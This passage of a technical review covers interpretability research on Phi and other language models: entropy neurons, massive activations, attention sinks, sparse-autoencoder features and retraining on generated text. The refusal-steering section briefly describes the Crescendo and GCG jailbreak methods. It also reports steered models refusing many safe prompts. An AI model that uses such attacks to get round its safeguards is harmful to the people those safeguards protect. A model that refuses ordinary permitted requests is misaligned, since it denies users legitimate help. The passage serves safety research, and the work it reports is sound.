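Dropout is one candidate for the real cause. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had a more pronounced null space, which might help entropy neurons form. Phi-1 was trained with dropout, and phi-2 may have been too. But according to *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024), the Llama models apparently were not, and Llama-2-7B still reaches about 80%. Dropout therefore can't be the only cause of strong entropy neurons.

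The method works on phi-2, and the same kind of mechanism is present. However, the team measured the effects on only 12,800 tokens of web text, half as many as for GPT-2 Small, and none of it resembled Phi's textbooks. This does not affect the null-space fraction, which depends only on the weights. A more serious limit is that the synthetic share of phi-2's training data is unknown. Repeating the analysis on phi-1.5 would be a much better test and would require only the published weights and some ordinary text.

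### Token frequency neurons

When a model has little idea what comes next, a reasonable fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues discovered a group of final-layer neurons that move the predictions towards or away from this fallback, and named them *token frequency neurons*. Such a neuron raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If *p* is a token's share of the training text, its entry in the frequency direction is

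*v* = log *p* − average of log *p* over the vocabulary

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the first is four times as common as the second, which is four times as common as the third. Their entries in the vector are 1.39, 0 and −1.39. Adding this vector to the scores quadruples the probability of the first token relative to the second, and of the second relative to the third.

To find these neurons, the team disabled each final-layer neuron and then restored the scores along the frequency direction to their original values. If much of the neuron's effect disappeared, the effect had depended on token frequency. In the clearest cases, about 60% of the effect disappeared in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

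A neuron's weights alone can be misleading about its role. One neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the scores of common tokens, yet it moves the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies in the training data. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the neuron corrects the model's tendency to predict common tokens too often.

"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" reports token frequency neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small, but no test for them on phi-2. Such a test would show more about the effect of synthetic data than the entropy neurons do. A token frequency neuron has to reflect which tokens are common in the corpus, whereas an entropy neuron can work without that information, since shrinking all the scores has the same effect whichever tokens are common. Generated textbooks surely differ from the web in which tokens are common. Words such as "therefore" and "example"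 are probably more frequent in textbooks, and usernames and product names rarer.

The test needs a table of token frequencies, which outsiders can't compile for Phi without its training text. For GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues substituted 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's corpus. Cosmopedia could similarly substitute for phi-1.5's corpus, but Cosmo-1B is a better subject because it was trained on Cosmopedia. A researcher could run the test on Cosmo-1B with frequencies from Cosmopedia and again with frequencies from a web corpus, to see which table accounts for more of the neurons' effect.

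The frequency tables will largely agree, because "the" and "of" are common everywhere, so only their differences would be informative. Some tokens may never occur in Cosmopedia, and the researcher would have to give them a small artificial frequency because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Even a clear result would show only that the neurons follow the corpus, since textbooks written by people might have the same effect.

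### Massive activations in phi-2

An entropy neuron enlarges the residual stream just before the output. In the middle layers, a few values can be even more extreme, thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, the four largest values are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median is 0.2.

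| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activations | 2,622 and 1,547 | 1,264 and 781 | above 100, by the definition |
| Dimensions | 1415 and 2533, of 4,096 | 2100 and 4743, of 5,120 | a few fixed ones, of 2,560 |
| Tokens | the first, and the first full stop or line break | the first only | the first, punctuation and line breaks, and some words with little meaning |
| Normalisation | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |

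Sun and colleagues chart phi-2's massive activations but don't list their exact sizes or dimension numbers. As in Llama-2, the activations appear in the early layers, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink near the end.

Massive activations also cause attention sinks. Each layer normalises the residual stream before its attention heads read it. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, for example, a token might have one value of 2,000 and 0.2 everywhere else. RMSNorm divides every value by the root of their mean square, which is about 31. The massive value becomes 64 and the others become 0.006, so almost everything specific to the token disappears. Any two tokens with massive activations in the same dimensions therefore give the attention heads nearly identical inputs. The heads can learn to attend to this fixed pattern when nothing else in the text is relevant.

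Sun and colleagues observed the normalisation effect in both phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. The first word of a text and a line break both had massive activations, and normalisation made their vectors extremely similar. Phi-2's attention concentrated on these tokens, so its attention sinks are not limited to the start of the text.

Llama-2-7B depends on its massive activations, which act as constants. Setting four of them to zero in one layer reduced the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0% to 36.8%, while fixing them at their average values changed almost nothing. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. Phi-2 probably relies on its massive activations too, but this is untested, because Sun and colleagues ran these interventions on the Llama-2 models and not on phi-2.

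Phi-2 has massive activations at more kinds of token than the two Llama-2 models in the table, but Sun and colleagues found Phi-2's pattern in Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Falcon-40B too. The three Llama-2 sizes each fall into a different group, so the pattern can vary even within one developer's model family. Phi-2's pattern is therefore no evidence of an effect from synthetic data.

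Interpretability researchers sometimes leave the first token out of their averages because its activations are unusual. This would not be enough in phi-2, where some line breaks and words such as "and" can also have massive activations. Code and textbooks contain many line breaks, so an average that includes sink tokens could mostly reflect a few of them.

### Massive weights and weaker sinks in phi-3

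In *House of Cards*, Oh and colleagues traced massive activations to the weights that produce them. They studied the chat-finetuned versions of phi-3-mini and phi-3-medium alongside models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In both phi-3 models, the massive activations appeared only at the first token, as in Llama-2-13B. But the first token received less attention than in Llama-2-13B, and most of the difference seemed to go to recent tokens.

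Phi-2 and phi-3 therefore differ in where massive activations appear, but the two studies used different prompts, which can affect where they appear. Sun and colleagues listed Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations at the first token, while Oh and colleagues found them only at the first full stop in their example. The phi-3 models' chat finetuning could also affect the location. Finetuning usually leaves massive activations in place, although Sun and colleagues found that it removed them from line breaks in Mixtral.

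Oh and colleagues define *massive weights* as the input weights of a few neurons in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that contains its neurons. The block is in the early layer where massive activations arise, which is the third layer in phi-3-mini and the sixth in phi-3-medium. To find the neurons, they feed the model the special token that marks the start of a text and choose those with the largest activations.

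The team then set these weights to zero. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing the massive weights of five neurons, about 0.0005% of the model's weights, cut average benchmark accuracy from 73.0% to 39.4%. Zeroing the input weights of all neurons in that layer except those five left accuracy at 71.0%. Phi-3-medium was much less sensitive to losing its massive weights, and the two Phi-3 sizes differed from each other.

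This is the most interesting departure among these Phi models, because a model that loses little without these weights may organise its early layers differently. Oh and colleagues suggest that dropout and longer training kept phi-3-medium from depending on a few weights. They report that both phi-3 models used dropout; phi-3-medium trained on about 45% more tokens. The explanation is plausible, but phi-3-medium is also more than three times larger, and they did not retrain either model to separate these factors.

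Synthetic data is a poor explanation for the difference, since phi-3-mini was trained with a similar recipe. Gemma-2, which is not known to be synthetic-heavy, departed even further from the Llama pattern. It kept nearly all its accuracy without its massive weights, and its attention favoured recent tokens. Gemma-2's architecture is a more direct explanation, because it normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward block as well as the input.

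Oh and colleagues also conclude that the pretraining dataset has little influence on massive activations, because Llama versions trained on different datasets behave alike. This is reasonable for the datasets they compared, but switching from web pages to generated textbooks is a much larger change than moving to a newer collection of training text, so extending the result to Phi requires further evidence.

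### Normalisation, architecture or training text?

Studies published in 2026 explain much more clearly where massive activations and sinks come from. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how they arise in the Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers process it the same way in every text and push its vector in a particular direction. A feed-forward block then enormously amplifies the vector along that direction.

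In Llama-2-7B, the amplification works roughly like squaring. A neuron in this kind of block multiplies two numbers, each calculated from its own set of input weights. For the neurons responsible, the two sets are nearly parallel, so an input that matches them 10 times as strongly produces an output about 100 times as large. Unusually large output weights then carry the result into a few dimensions of the residual stream. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reported similar observations and called such exceptionally influential weights *super weights*. Massive weights, which are on the neurons' input side, and super weights thus seem to be parts of the same mechanism.

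Studies agree well on where massive activations originate. Three of them (Sun, Chen and colleagues; Oh and colleagues; Sun, Canziani and colleagues) place the origin in the second layer of Llama-2-7B and the fourth layer of Llama-2-13B. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that a single layer produces the massive activations in Qwen3-4B. The feed-forward block in that layer is mainly responsible for them, and the RMSNorm before it helps set their size. The title's claim may be too strong for Phi, because Oh and colleagues saw a few further increases in phi-3 after the initial jump.

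Sun, Canziani and colleagues then repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch on the same web corpus, changing one aspect of the design or training each time. This let them isolate the effect of each change, which comparisons of released models cannot do. The table shows some of their results. The sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

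| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with a function that limits each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Shrink each attention head from 128 dimensions to 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Let each head adjust its own output to suit the context | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
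| Train only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Remove the penalty on large weights | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Train on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The largest activation varies from 153 to over 38,000 and the sink ratio from 4% to 63% while the source of the text stays the same. Changing the normalisation nearly eliminates massive activations but leaves the sinks, so massive activations are only one way to create a sink. In an earlier experiment consistent with this, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 an extra learned item to attend to. Massive activations disappeared, and the model predicted text equally well.

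These results make design and training settings the better explanation for most of what researchers have seen in Phi. Phi-2 and phi-3 normalise the input to each block, as Llama does, so both should develop massive activations regardless of their training text. Phi-3's weaker sinks are well within the range that training settings can produce, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that poorly chosen learning rates alone could cut the sink ratio from about 50% to under 20%. Phi-2's attention heads have 80 dimensions, compared with 128 in Llama-2, which would tend to weaken its sinks slightly even if the training text were identical.

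None of these studies compared web text with generated text, however, so they can't rule out an effect from the training text. Such an effect might come through rare tokens. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary token at the start of a text, over 98% developed massive activations in every model they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial random values, probably because training seldom included them. If many of phi-1.5's tokens were rare in its training text, as its web-derived tokeniser suggests, it should have more exceptions. Anyone can check this by running the published model on each token in turn.

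Training text could also influence sinks through how much distant context helps predict the next word. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks became much rarer when they excluded predictions with short contexts, and they conclude that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words. If the next word depends on earlier paragraphs more in textbooks than on web pages, training on textbooks might weaken sinks. Testing this would require new models, but they could be small. The GPT-2 models of Sun, Chen and colleagues developed massive activations after about 2 billion tokens. Cosmopedia is over ten times that size, so a researcher could train one such model on it and another on web text without repeating any documents.

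## Sparse-autoencoder features in Phi-3 and in models retrained on generated text

Researchers can look for entropy neurons and attention sinks directly in a model, but to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they must first train a second network that represents the model's activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. SAEs work on Phi-3-mini, where researchers have found features that make the model refuse requests, as they have in Llama 3.1. But Phi-3's training data was mostly web text, and its refusals probably come mainly from finetuning, so this result provides little evidence about the effects of synthetic data.

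An experiment on Pythia and Gemma is more informative because it has a proper control. Researchers retrained some copies of each model on the model's own output and, as the control, others on human text. SAEs trained on the original models fitted the copies retrained on model output increasingly badly, but training the SAEs further restored most of the fit.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3-mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream at every sixth layer of Phi-3-mini. They used the one at layer 6, which had by far the lowest training loss. It has 24,576 features, eight for each dimension of the residual stream, and uses 32 of them to represent each token. They trained it on about 2 billion tokens. About 86% of the training examples were web text, and most of the rest were conversations with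 chatbots.

To steer the model, the team clamped a feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. Let **x** be the residual stream at a token, *z* the feature's normal activation, *c* the chosen value and **d** the feature's direction in the residual stream, a vector of length 1. An SAE never reconstructs **x** exactly, so the team added the missing part back. Everything except the clamped feature then cancels out, and the next layer receives

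**x** + (*c* − *z*)**d**

If the feature is normally inactive and *c* is 12, clamping adds the same vector of length 12 at every token, whatever the prompt is about.

To find candidate features for steering, O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then steered the model by clamping each feature to 12 and tested it on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests often disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts. Feature 22373 raised this to 97% and feature 20528 to 84%. Most of the others changed little, and a few made the model refuse less often, so a feature can evidently be active during a refusal without causing it.

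The table compares results for these two features on the full test sets with results for a system prompt that warns against harmful content. It also includes Llama 3.1 8B, on which the team repeated the whole procedure. All figures are percentages.

| Model and setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, unsteered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
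| Phi-3-mini, system prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feature 28305 at 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feature 28305 at 4 | 84.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

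Steering also helped against Crescendo, an attack in which another model leads up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns. Clamping feature 22373 to 12 cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 33%. The system prompt did slightly better, at 29%, and hardly affected benchmark scores.

### What the steering cost

Setting feature 22373 to 10 raised Phi-3-mini's refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 percentage points and of safe prompts by 35. Feature 20528 was more selective, raising them by 21 and 13 points. O'Brien and colleagues used 22373 for their main experiments because it had the stronger effect, so their headline results understate how selective the method can be.

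Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, offer a possible reason for the extra refusals. They studied chat models from the Llama and Qwen families and found separate directions in the residual stream for harmfulness and refusal. To distinguish the two, they followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to make the models answer yes, while steering along the refusal direction left the answer at no, even though it makes a model refuse ordinary requests. If feature 22373 resembles the refusal direction, it would produce refusals without changing which requests the model classifies as harmful. Asking Phi-3-mini the same question while steering with this feature would test this.

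The losses on MMLU and GSM8K are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers. The steered model got more questions wrong in harmless subjects such as mathematics as well as in sensitive ones. On MMLU, which has four options per question, it chose C far too often, and at a steering value of 12 it scored only 11 points above guessing.

The SAE's imperfect reconstruction does not explain the drop in benchmark scores under steering. When the team ran Phi-3-mini on the SAE's reconstruction without steering, it lost about 2 points on MMLU and gained 3 on GSM8K. Clamping feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy, could lower the benchmark scores even more than steering refusal did. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The most likely cause is the strength of the steering.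 Adding a large constant vector at every token will disturb whatever information later layers use from nearby directions, though O'Brien and colleagues did not trace how this happens.

Gentler steering was enough in one case, the GCG attack, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure". Clamping features 20528 and 22373 together to 4 reduced the attack's success rate from 54% to 13%. It also lowered the MMLU score by 3 points but did not change the GSM8K score. However, the team had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, and an attacker who knew about the steering could optimise them against the steered model.

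The team also tried steering only when a separate classifier flagged a prompt as unsafe. Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts rose by 28 points instead of 38, and the side effects were much smaller. The classifier came from Wild Guard's developers, so it may perform worse on other prompts.

#### Phi-3 beside Llama

Llama 3.1 shows the same trade-off, with more refusals, more mistaken refusals and lower benchmark scores. This supports transfer because the method also works on Phi-3-mini, and both models have a single feature that can cause refusal. It doesn't support reusing one model's SAE on another, since the team trained a separate SAE for each model and the feature numbers are unrelated.

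Feature 20528 in Phi-3-mini and feature 28305 in Llama (at 2.5) raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 21 and 20 points, respectively, and lowered MMLU scores by 11 and 9 points. On GSM8K, though, Phi-3-mini lost 6 points and Llama lost 18. This is far too little evidence to conclude that synthetic-heavy models have sturdier procedural circuits. The comparison rests on one feature in each model, and another feature, 22373, badly lowered Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score. The two models also differ in much besides their training text.

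The two models might also look alike because both SAEs were trained mainly on web pages, so their dictionaries describe how each model processes such text. A feature that Phi-3-mini uses only for textbook prose might be missing from its SAE's dictionary. Training two SAEs on the same layer, one with web text and one with generated textbooks such as Cosmopedia, would show how much the training text matters.

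Some researchers doubt that SAEs are a good way to steer any model, because simpler methods have done better in earlier comparisons. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) attributes part of this gap to how features are labelled. SAE steering performed about as well as LoRA, a light form of finetuning, when features were labelled by a different method from the one used for Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by choosing refusal features for their measured effect. But they started from a single prompt and a fairly small dictionary, so they could easily have missed a feature with fewer side effects.

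### Steering towards a format

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) obtained steering directions by contrasting prompts instead of using an SAE. They gave a model requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", each with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. They then averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last token and scaled the result to a vector **u** of length 1.

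During generation, they added *c***u** to the residual stream at one layer, for every token, with

*c* = *m* − **x**·**u**

Here **x**·**u** measures how far the residual stream already points along **u**, and *m* is its average when the prompt contains the instruction. If *m* is 5 and the current value is 1.5, the method adds 3.5**u**. This is clamping, but Stolfo and colleagues used a more natural target, the level the model reaches by itself when given the instruction. O'Brien and colleagues instead increased the value until the answers changed.

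The team tested Phi-3-mini, two Gemma 2 models and Mistral 7B on 163 prompts about format from IFEval, the benchmark on which phi-4 later did poorly. Without the format instruction, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With it, they already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models.

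In Phi-3-mini, the instructions that gained most included writing in lower case and highlighting parts of the text. An instruction to end with a particular sentence gave uneven results, presumably because the sentence differed from prompt to prompt and averaging blurred it.

Phi-3-mini's activations also contain a clear trace of some instructions. The activations were more similar for two unrelated requests that both asked for an answer in Urdu than for the same request with and without that instruction. When the team multiplied the vectors by the unembedding, the one for JSON raised the scores of tokens such as `json` and an opening bracket. The vector for Urdu raised the scores of "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it seems to represent associations with the language as well as the language itself.

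Steering appears to reduce answer quality only slightly. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, then score the models' answers against them. Steering lowered the scores about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt did. In a few cases the model repeated itself or produced nonsense. The researchers did not run MMLU or GSM8K on the steered models, so it is unclear whether format steering harms general ability less than refusal steering does. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed steering strength overemphasised the instruction and degraded the text, and proposes adjusting the strength at each step.

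Stolfo and colleagues also found that vectors from the finetuned Gemma 2 models work unchanged in the base versions. The vectors improved the format of the base models' answers, and in the 2-billion-parameter model they worked better than the base model's own vectors. But the two versions share their pretraining, so this is the easiest kind of transfer. The same test isn't possible on Phi-3-mini, because Microsoft has released only the finetuned version.

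### Other SAEs for Phi, and none for phi-4

At least two more collections of SAEs exist for Phi-3-mini. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, describes eight sets covering layers 8 to 28. They were trained on text from two instruction-and-answer datasets, OpenHermes and LaMini, and from Phi-3-mini itself, so they might capture features that O'Brien and colleagues' web-trained SAE lacks. The Hugging Face page *Sparse Autoencoders for Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct* offers SAEs with 49,152 features for layers 21 to 23.

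Nobody appears to have published an SAE for phi-4, which is a pity because the model's training mixture is public. An SAE trained on phi-4 could also show how much the finetuning that produced Phi-4-reasoning changed the model's features, if the SAE still fits the finetuned model.

### Five generations of retraining

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, studied what happens to an existing SAE when its model is trained on generated text. They started with two models pretrained on human text, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Each model generated about 5 million tokens, and the team trained it further on them. The retrained model then generated the text for the next round. This process, called a *self-consuming loop*, ran for five generations.

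Further training changes a model regardless of the text used, so Gupte and colleagues also retrained each original model for five generations on fresh human text from the Pile. Both lines of models trained on the same number of tokens for the same number of updates, with a single pass over each generation's text. This comparison therefore avoids most of the confounds in comparing Phi with Pythia.

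They express every result as *damage*, the amount by which the self-trained model scores worse than the control of the same generation:

damage = *s* × (control's score − self-trained model's score)

The sign *s* is 1 for measures where higher is better and −1 where lower is better. If an SAE accounts for 80% of the variance in the control's activations and 70% in the self-trained model's, the damage is 0.10. If its reconstruction error is 0.4 for the control and 0.5 for the self-trained model, the damage is again 0.10, because −1 × (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.10. Both lines start from the same model, so the damage is initially zero.

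The team measured damage under two conditions. In the *frozen* condition, they applied an SAE trained on the original model, unchanged, to every later generation. In the *fine-tuned* condition, they first trained that SAE a little further on the activations of the model being tested. For Pythia, they used layer 8 of 12 and compared SAEs of three widths and three designs. For Gemma, they used one design at early, middle and late layers (5, 12 and 19).

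The self-trained models became much worse at predicting human text. By the fifth generation, perplexity was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The perplexity of Pythia's control also rose, from 23.2 to about 30, so the training settings themselves did some harm. The damage measure subtracts this harm, assuming it is the same in the self-trained and control models.

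| | Pythia, layer 8 | Gemma, early layer | Gemma, middle layer | Gemma, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with the frozen SAE | worse with every generation | almost unchanged | moderately worse | much worse, and still worsening |
| Reconstruction after fine-tuning | mostly restored | restored | restored | restored, with slightly more features active |
| Detecting a concept from a few features, after fine-tuning | still impaired | little damage | mostly repaired | no consistent trend |

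The frozen SAE failed progressively in Pythia for every width and design, and the widest dictionary degraded most. Gupte and colleagues suggest that Gemma's early layers mostly track the structure of the text, which changes little when a model writes the text, while later layers depend more on meaning. They observed the pattern but didn't test this explanation.

Fine-tuning closed most of the gap in reconstruction, even at Gemma's late layer. The changed activations were evidently still easy to describe with a few features at a time, but the old dictionary no longer had the right ones.

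### Why a concept can stay spread out

The last row of the table comes from *sparse probing*, which tests whether individual features, or *latents*, correspond to recognisable concepts. The team trained simple classifiers to detect a concept, such as the programming language of a snippet, first from only the one, two or five most relevant latents and then from all of them. In the self-trained Pythia models, the classifiers with few latents did worse than in the control. The drop was largest with a single latent, and fine-tuning the SAE did not fix this. The classifiers with every latent did about as well as before, so the information was still in the SAE's output, but less of it was in any one latent.

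Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen by analysing a simplified, purely linear autoencoder, which can go wrong in two separate ways.

First, a frozen dictionary's error can rise because its directions no longer match the model's activations. In a two-dimensional example, the activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary has room for only one direction. It keeps the first axis and loses the second, for an error of 1. If retraining rotates the activations by 30 degrees, the frozen dictionary's error rises to 9 × sin² 30° + 1 × cos² 30° = 3, while a dictionary rotated with them would still have an error of 1. Fine-tuning the dictionary removes this difference of 2. If the variances instead rose to 12 and 4 without any rotation, both dictionaries would have an error of 4, and fine-tuning would not reduce it.

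The dictionary can also cover the right space with the wrong axes. If a dictionary has one latent for football and another for the past tense, rotating it by 45 degrees changes its directions from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

| Text | Original latents | Rotated latents |
|---|---|---|
| About football, present tense | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Another subject, past tense | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
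| About football, past tense | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Another subject, present tense | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Reconstruction remains perfect. For the first text, it gives 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) − 0.71 × (−0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 0) apart from rounding. A classifier with both latents also loses nothing, because it can subtract the second from the first and divide by 1.41, which gives 1 for both football texts and 0 for the others.

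A classifier that uses a single latent is less accurate after the rotation. The first rotated latent is 0.71 both for present-tense text about football and for past-tense text about something else. If the four kinds of text are equally common, no cut-off on either rotated latent can correctly identify whether a text is about football more than 75% of the time, compared with 100% before the rotation. An interpretability researcher would also struggle to interpret the first latent, because it responds to both football and the past tense and doesn't seem to represent either one alone.

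A real SAE has some protection against this because its training rewards using few latents. In the table, the original dictionary uses one latent per text on average and the rotated one uses 1.25, so training should favour the original. Real SAEs also don't normally allow negative activations. The argument therefore shows, as Gupte and colleagues say, that good reconstruction can't guarantee meaningful latents, but it doesn't show that retraining rotated anything. They also only adapted the old SAE, and one trained from scratch on the fifth-generation Pythia might have found cleaner latents.

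Gemma did not show the lasting spread. Fine-tuning largely repaired the damage at the middle layer, the only one with a clear and sustained loss. This may be because the larger model has more room for separate features. Or Gemma may simply have changed less than Pythia did, because the team trained it with a lower learning rate and in a number format so coarse that very small updates can round to zero. Gupte and colleagues advise caution in comparing the size of the effects.

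### Whether the tests of SAEs are reliable

The finding that Pythia's concepts stayed spread out depends on SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin's 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives reasons to doubt parts of SAEBench. Chanin repeated the tests on the same SAE with different random seeds and tracked other SAEs' scores during training. He also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features to check whether high-scoring SAEs had found them.

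Two of the tests performed poorly, and Gupte and colleagues used both. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as male professors and female nurses. The tester switches off the latents most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. *Targeted probe perturbation* switches off the latents for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse.

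Chanin found that when the tests switched off 500 latents, scores on both fell over the course of training, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. With the more usual 10, scores on the first test still fell for two of four SAEs. On the artificial data, when many latents were off, high scores on that test went with poor recovery of the true features. The second test is also very noisy. With 50 latents off, its average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use either test to evaluate SAEs.

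The first test in the retraining experiment showed some damage in both models, and fine-tuning didn't reliably remove it. The second test showed no clear pattern. Given Chanin's audit, neither result deserves much weight.

Sparse probing was more reliable. With five latents, two runs need to differ by only about 1.2 percentage points for the difference to exceed the noise. With one latent, where the damage to Pythia was greatest, the threshold is about 3.5 points. The one-latent test also failed to rank similar SAEs consistently. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, and a different variant scored best with each seed. The most reliable version of the test he tried used 113 datasets instead of five, and it would be worth repeating the retraining experiment with that version. This noise could also have hidden a lasting spread in Gemma.

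Plain reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any test in the audit. The frozen SAE's failure is therefore the best-supported result of the retraining experiment, and the lasting spread in Pythia is more tentative.

Gupte and colleagues cite two further warnings about SAEs in general. Some standard scores are surprisingly good even for SAEs trained on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds can also learn different features. If a feature appeared in only one of the dictionaries from Phi-3-mini and Llama, the cause could therefore be the SAE's seed rather than a difference between the models.

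### How far the retraining result applies to Phi

Gupte and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of one kind of generated text, but that text has little in common with Phi's.

| | phi-1.5 | Self-trained Pythia and Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | from scratch | after pretraining on human text |
| Author of the synthetic text | a separate teacher model, probably GPT-3.5 | the previous version of the same model |
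| Prompts | 20,000 chosen topics, with web samples | none |
| Tokens seen | 150 billion | about 26 million over five generations |

The experiment probably overstates what would happen in Phi because of the kind of text it uses. A 160-million-parameter model with no prompt and no filter writes a lot of rambling nonsense, and each generation learns from the last one's mistakes. Phi-1.5 learned from orderly lessons written by a far stronger model, never from its own output. The frozen SAE may have failed partly because the self-trained models had become poor language models. A second control could test this, such as a model retrained on scrambled human text until it predicted as badly as the self-trained one.

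The amount of training suggests the opposite. Pythia had been trained on 300 billion tokens before the experiment, and retraining added less than 0.01% to that. Its features had already formed on human text and only had to persist through retraining. In phi-1.5, nearly all the features for English prose had to form on generated text, so they could differ much more from those of a web-trained model. They could also hardly differ at all, if the same features are the most useful ones. Experiments that start from a pretrained model cannot determine which is true.

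The results could also be due to chance. Gupte and colleagues trained only one line of models of each kind, and their error bars cover the fine-tuning of the SAE but not the training of the model. The steady growth of the damage over five generations is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model inherits the quirks of the one before, so an accident in the first generation could persist through all the others.

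The most direct improvement would be to keep Gupte and colleagues' design but replace the raw samples with Cosmopedia's textbooks. Each generation needs only about 5 million tokens, so running several seeds would be practical. If the frozen SAE then failed no faster than it does on human text, the damage seen so far would be due to the poor quality of the text rather than the fact that a model generated it.
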